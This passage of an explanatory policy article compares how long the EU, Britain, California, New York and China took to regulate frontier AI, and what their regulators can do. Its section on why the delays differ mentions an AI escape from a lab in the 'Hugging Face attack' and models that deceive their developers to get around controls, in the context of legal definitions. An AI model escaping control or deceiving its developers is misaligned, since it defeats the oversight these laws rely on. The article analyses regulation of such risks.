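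Critics think the office is too slow. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. An open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By that estimate, the Commission has until early February 2027 to set that tone. It also has a reason to hesitate. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price".

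### Britain's missing bill

In November 2022 the United Kingdom's policy was to rely on its many existing regulators to oversee AI. In a paper that July, the government had told them to regulate uses of AI lightly, and not to regulate the technology itself. The country now has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Those that gave evidence to Parliament in February 2026, including the communications and data protection regulators, have no power to approve or refuse a new AI product.

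Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in October 2023 that companies shouldn't mark their own homework, but that Britain would "not rush to regulate". His government created UK AISI and kept developers' cooperation with it voluntary.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised something firmer: "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the idea in vaguer words. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the press reported that summer that the planned bill would turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and make UK AISI an independent public body.

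The UK government never published its narrow AI bill. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported that by June 2025 ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid scaring off investment. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, planned a "comprehensive" bill for the next session that would also cover copyright. Including copyright made the task much harder, because the AI industry was already in dispute over it with musicians such as Elton John and Paul McCartney. *The upcoming King’s Speech*, a March 2026 opinion article in Computer Weekly, said 20 months had passed without a bill or a consultation.

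Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister but has not revived the bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has also rejected a "kill switch" for AI models. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence. Its next debate is scheduled for November 13, but private members' bills rarely pass without the government's support.

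The UK government last stated its position on October 12, when its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already in the House of Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, pointed out that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. Even the rule on reporting incidents might apply only to the victims of an attack, such as a power company, she told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

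### One British regulator or thirteen

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called on September 14 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement". In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee observes that British law mostly applies once an AI system is in use, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. The proposed regulator could test systems before release and withdraw dangerous ones. The government's reply was due by November 14.

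The existing regulators had told the committee that they would prefer a body to coordinate them. They have an interest in saying so, because a new regulator could take over some of their work, but they also made the reasonable argument that sector regulators know their own fields. They seemed more worried about money than about their powers. The equality regulator's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said amounts to a 35 percent cut.

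The law firm Brabners also argues against a single body. In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn that a central regulator could impose one approach on industries as different as healthcare and legal services. This is a fair objection to the committee's plan, which covers AI in every sector, but a much weaker one to the 2025 proposal by Ritchie and colleagues for a regulator that would oversee only the development of the most advanced AI. Under their "principles-based" approach, the law would set broad aims and the regulator would judge whether each company's methods meet them. Like any broad delegation, this gives up certainty for flexibility, and the regulator would need staff good enough to win arguments with the company's engineers.

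UK AISI has such staff, but the Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that it should not become the regulator. It reasoned that companies give UK AISI access because they trust it as a technical body, and that they might be less open with a body that could fine them. This argument weakened in 2026, when the Trump administration stopped testers outside the United States from getting early access to American models. UK AISI's testing resumed only that autumn, so the companies' goodwill had not been enough to maintain access. A legal right to test any model sold in Britain might have given ministers a firmer basis for demanding access, although a developer could respond by not selling there.

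### Two Californian bills and a new office in New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The first version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to receive developers' safety certifications. After companies objected, legislators replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have updated the definition of a covered model and written rules for audits by January 2027.

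California's SB 53 assigns oversight of frontier AI developers to existing state offices. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles earthquakes and wildfires. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the technology department recommends changes to the law's definitions each year. None of these offices tests models or can block their release.

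In his veto message, Newsom mostly objected to how SB 1047 chose which models to cover. SB 53 created no new regulator, but that may not be why he signed it, because the bill also dropped the duty to be able to shut a model down and much of the developers' liability. Using existing offices did save time, and SB 53 took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended law instead creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules and charge large developers for its costs. Developers will have 72 hours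 to report an incident, and repeat violations will carry penalties of up to $3 million.

The RAISE Act takes effect just over a year after Hochul signed it, about four times the wait for SB 53. Legislators spent part of that year passing the agreed amendments, so the new office accounts for only part of the delay. New York will have officials whose job is to notice when the law is out of date, while California relies on people with other duties to do this. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

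New York has nothing to enforce until January, and California seems to have imposed no public penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. SB 53 makes it an offence for a large developer to break its published framework, but companies write these frameworks themselves, and vague wording gives them a good defence.

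### Why the delays are not like for like

The governments in the table were regulating different risks, so their rules would treat an escape like the Hugging Face attack differently. China's measures wouldn't apply to an escape from a Chinese laboratory if the company had not offered the model to the public. The EU's Act may exempt it. California counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A second definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception. In Britain, the developer would not have to report the escape to anyone.

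If only rules about catastrophic risk count, the EU replaces China in first place, at 32 months, though it couldn't impose penalties until month 44. California could impose them from month 37, so it was the first of these governments with rules on catastrophic risk that an official could enforce. However, its maximum penalty is far smaller than the EU's.

The jurisdictions also started from different points. China already had a filing system for algorithms that it could extend to chatbots. The EU had a draft law, which helped but also meant that negotiators had to fit general-purpose models into a structure built for something else. California's legislators didn't introduce SB 1047 until February 2024, and New York's bill dates from March 2025. Measuring from the date when legislators or officials first proposed each set of rules therefore gives a different comparison.

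| Government | Clock starts | Months until rules took effect |
|---|---|---|
| China | CAC's draft, April 2023 | 4 |
| European Union | Parliament's text on general-purpose AI, June 2023 | 26 |
| California | SB 1047, February 2024 | 23 |
| New York | RAISE Act, March 2025 | 22 |

The three democracies that passed rules took about the same time once they had started, and most of the gap between California and New York in the first table comes from when each began. The EU's figure would be 51 months if counted from the Commission's original proposal, so these numbers also depend on the chosen starting point. They still suggest that lacking a regulator may delay the start of work on rules more than it slows the work afterwards.

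Political systems also differ in how many officials and institutions can block a rule. In China, seven agencies had to agree. An EU law needs a proposal from the Commission and the consent of the Parliament and most member states. In California and New York, a bill must pass two chambers and then go to the governor, who forced the biggest changes in both states.

The number of veto points explains China's speed, but not why Britain didn't come second. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants, and Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024. Public opinion was not an obstacle either, since 88 percent of Britons in a survey cited by Mediafax wanted the government to be able to stop an AI product that posed a serious risk. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly American investment, from companies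 that could easily go elsewhere. California had less to fear because so many of the developers and their staff are already there, and the EU's market is too large for most companies to abandon. Britain has neither advantage, so its ministers let Washington's opposition delay a bill that Parliament would probably have passed.
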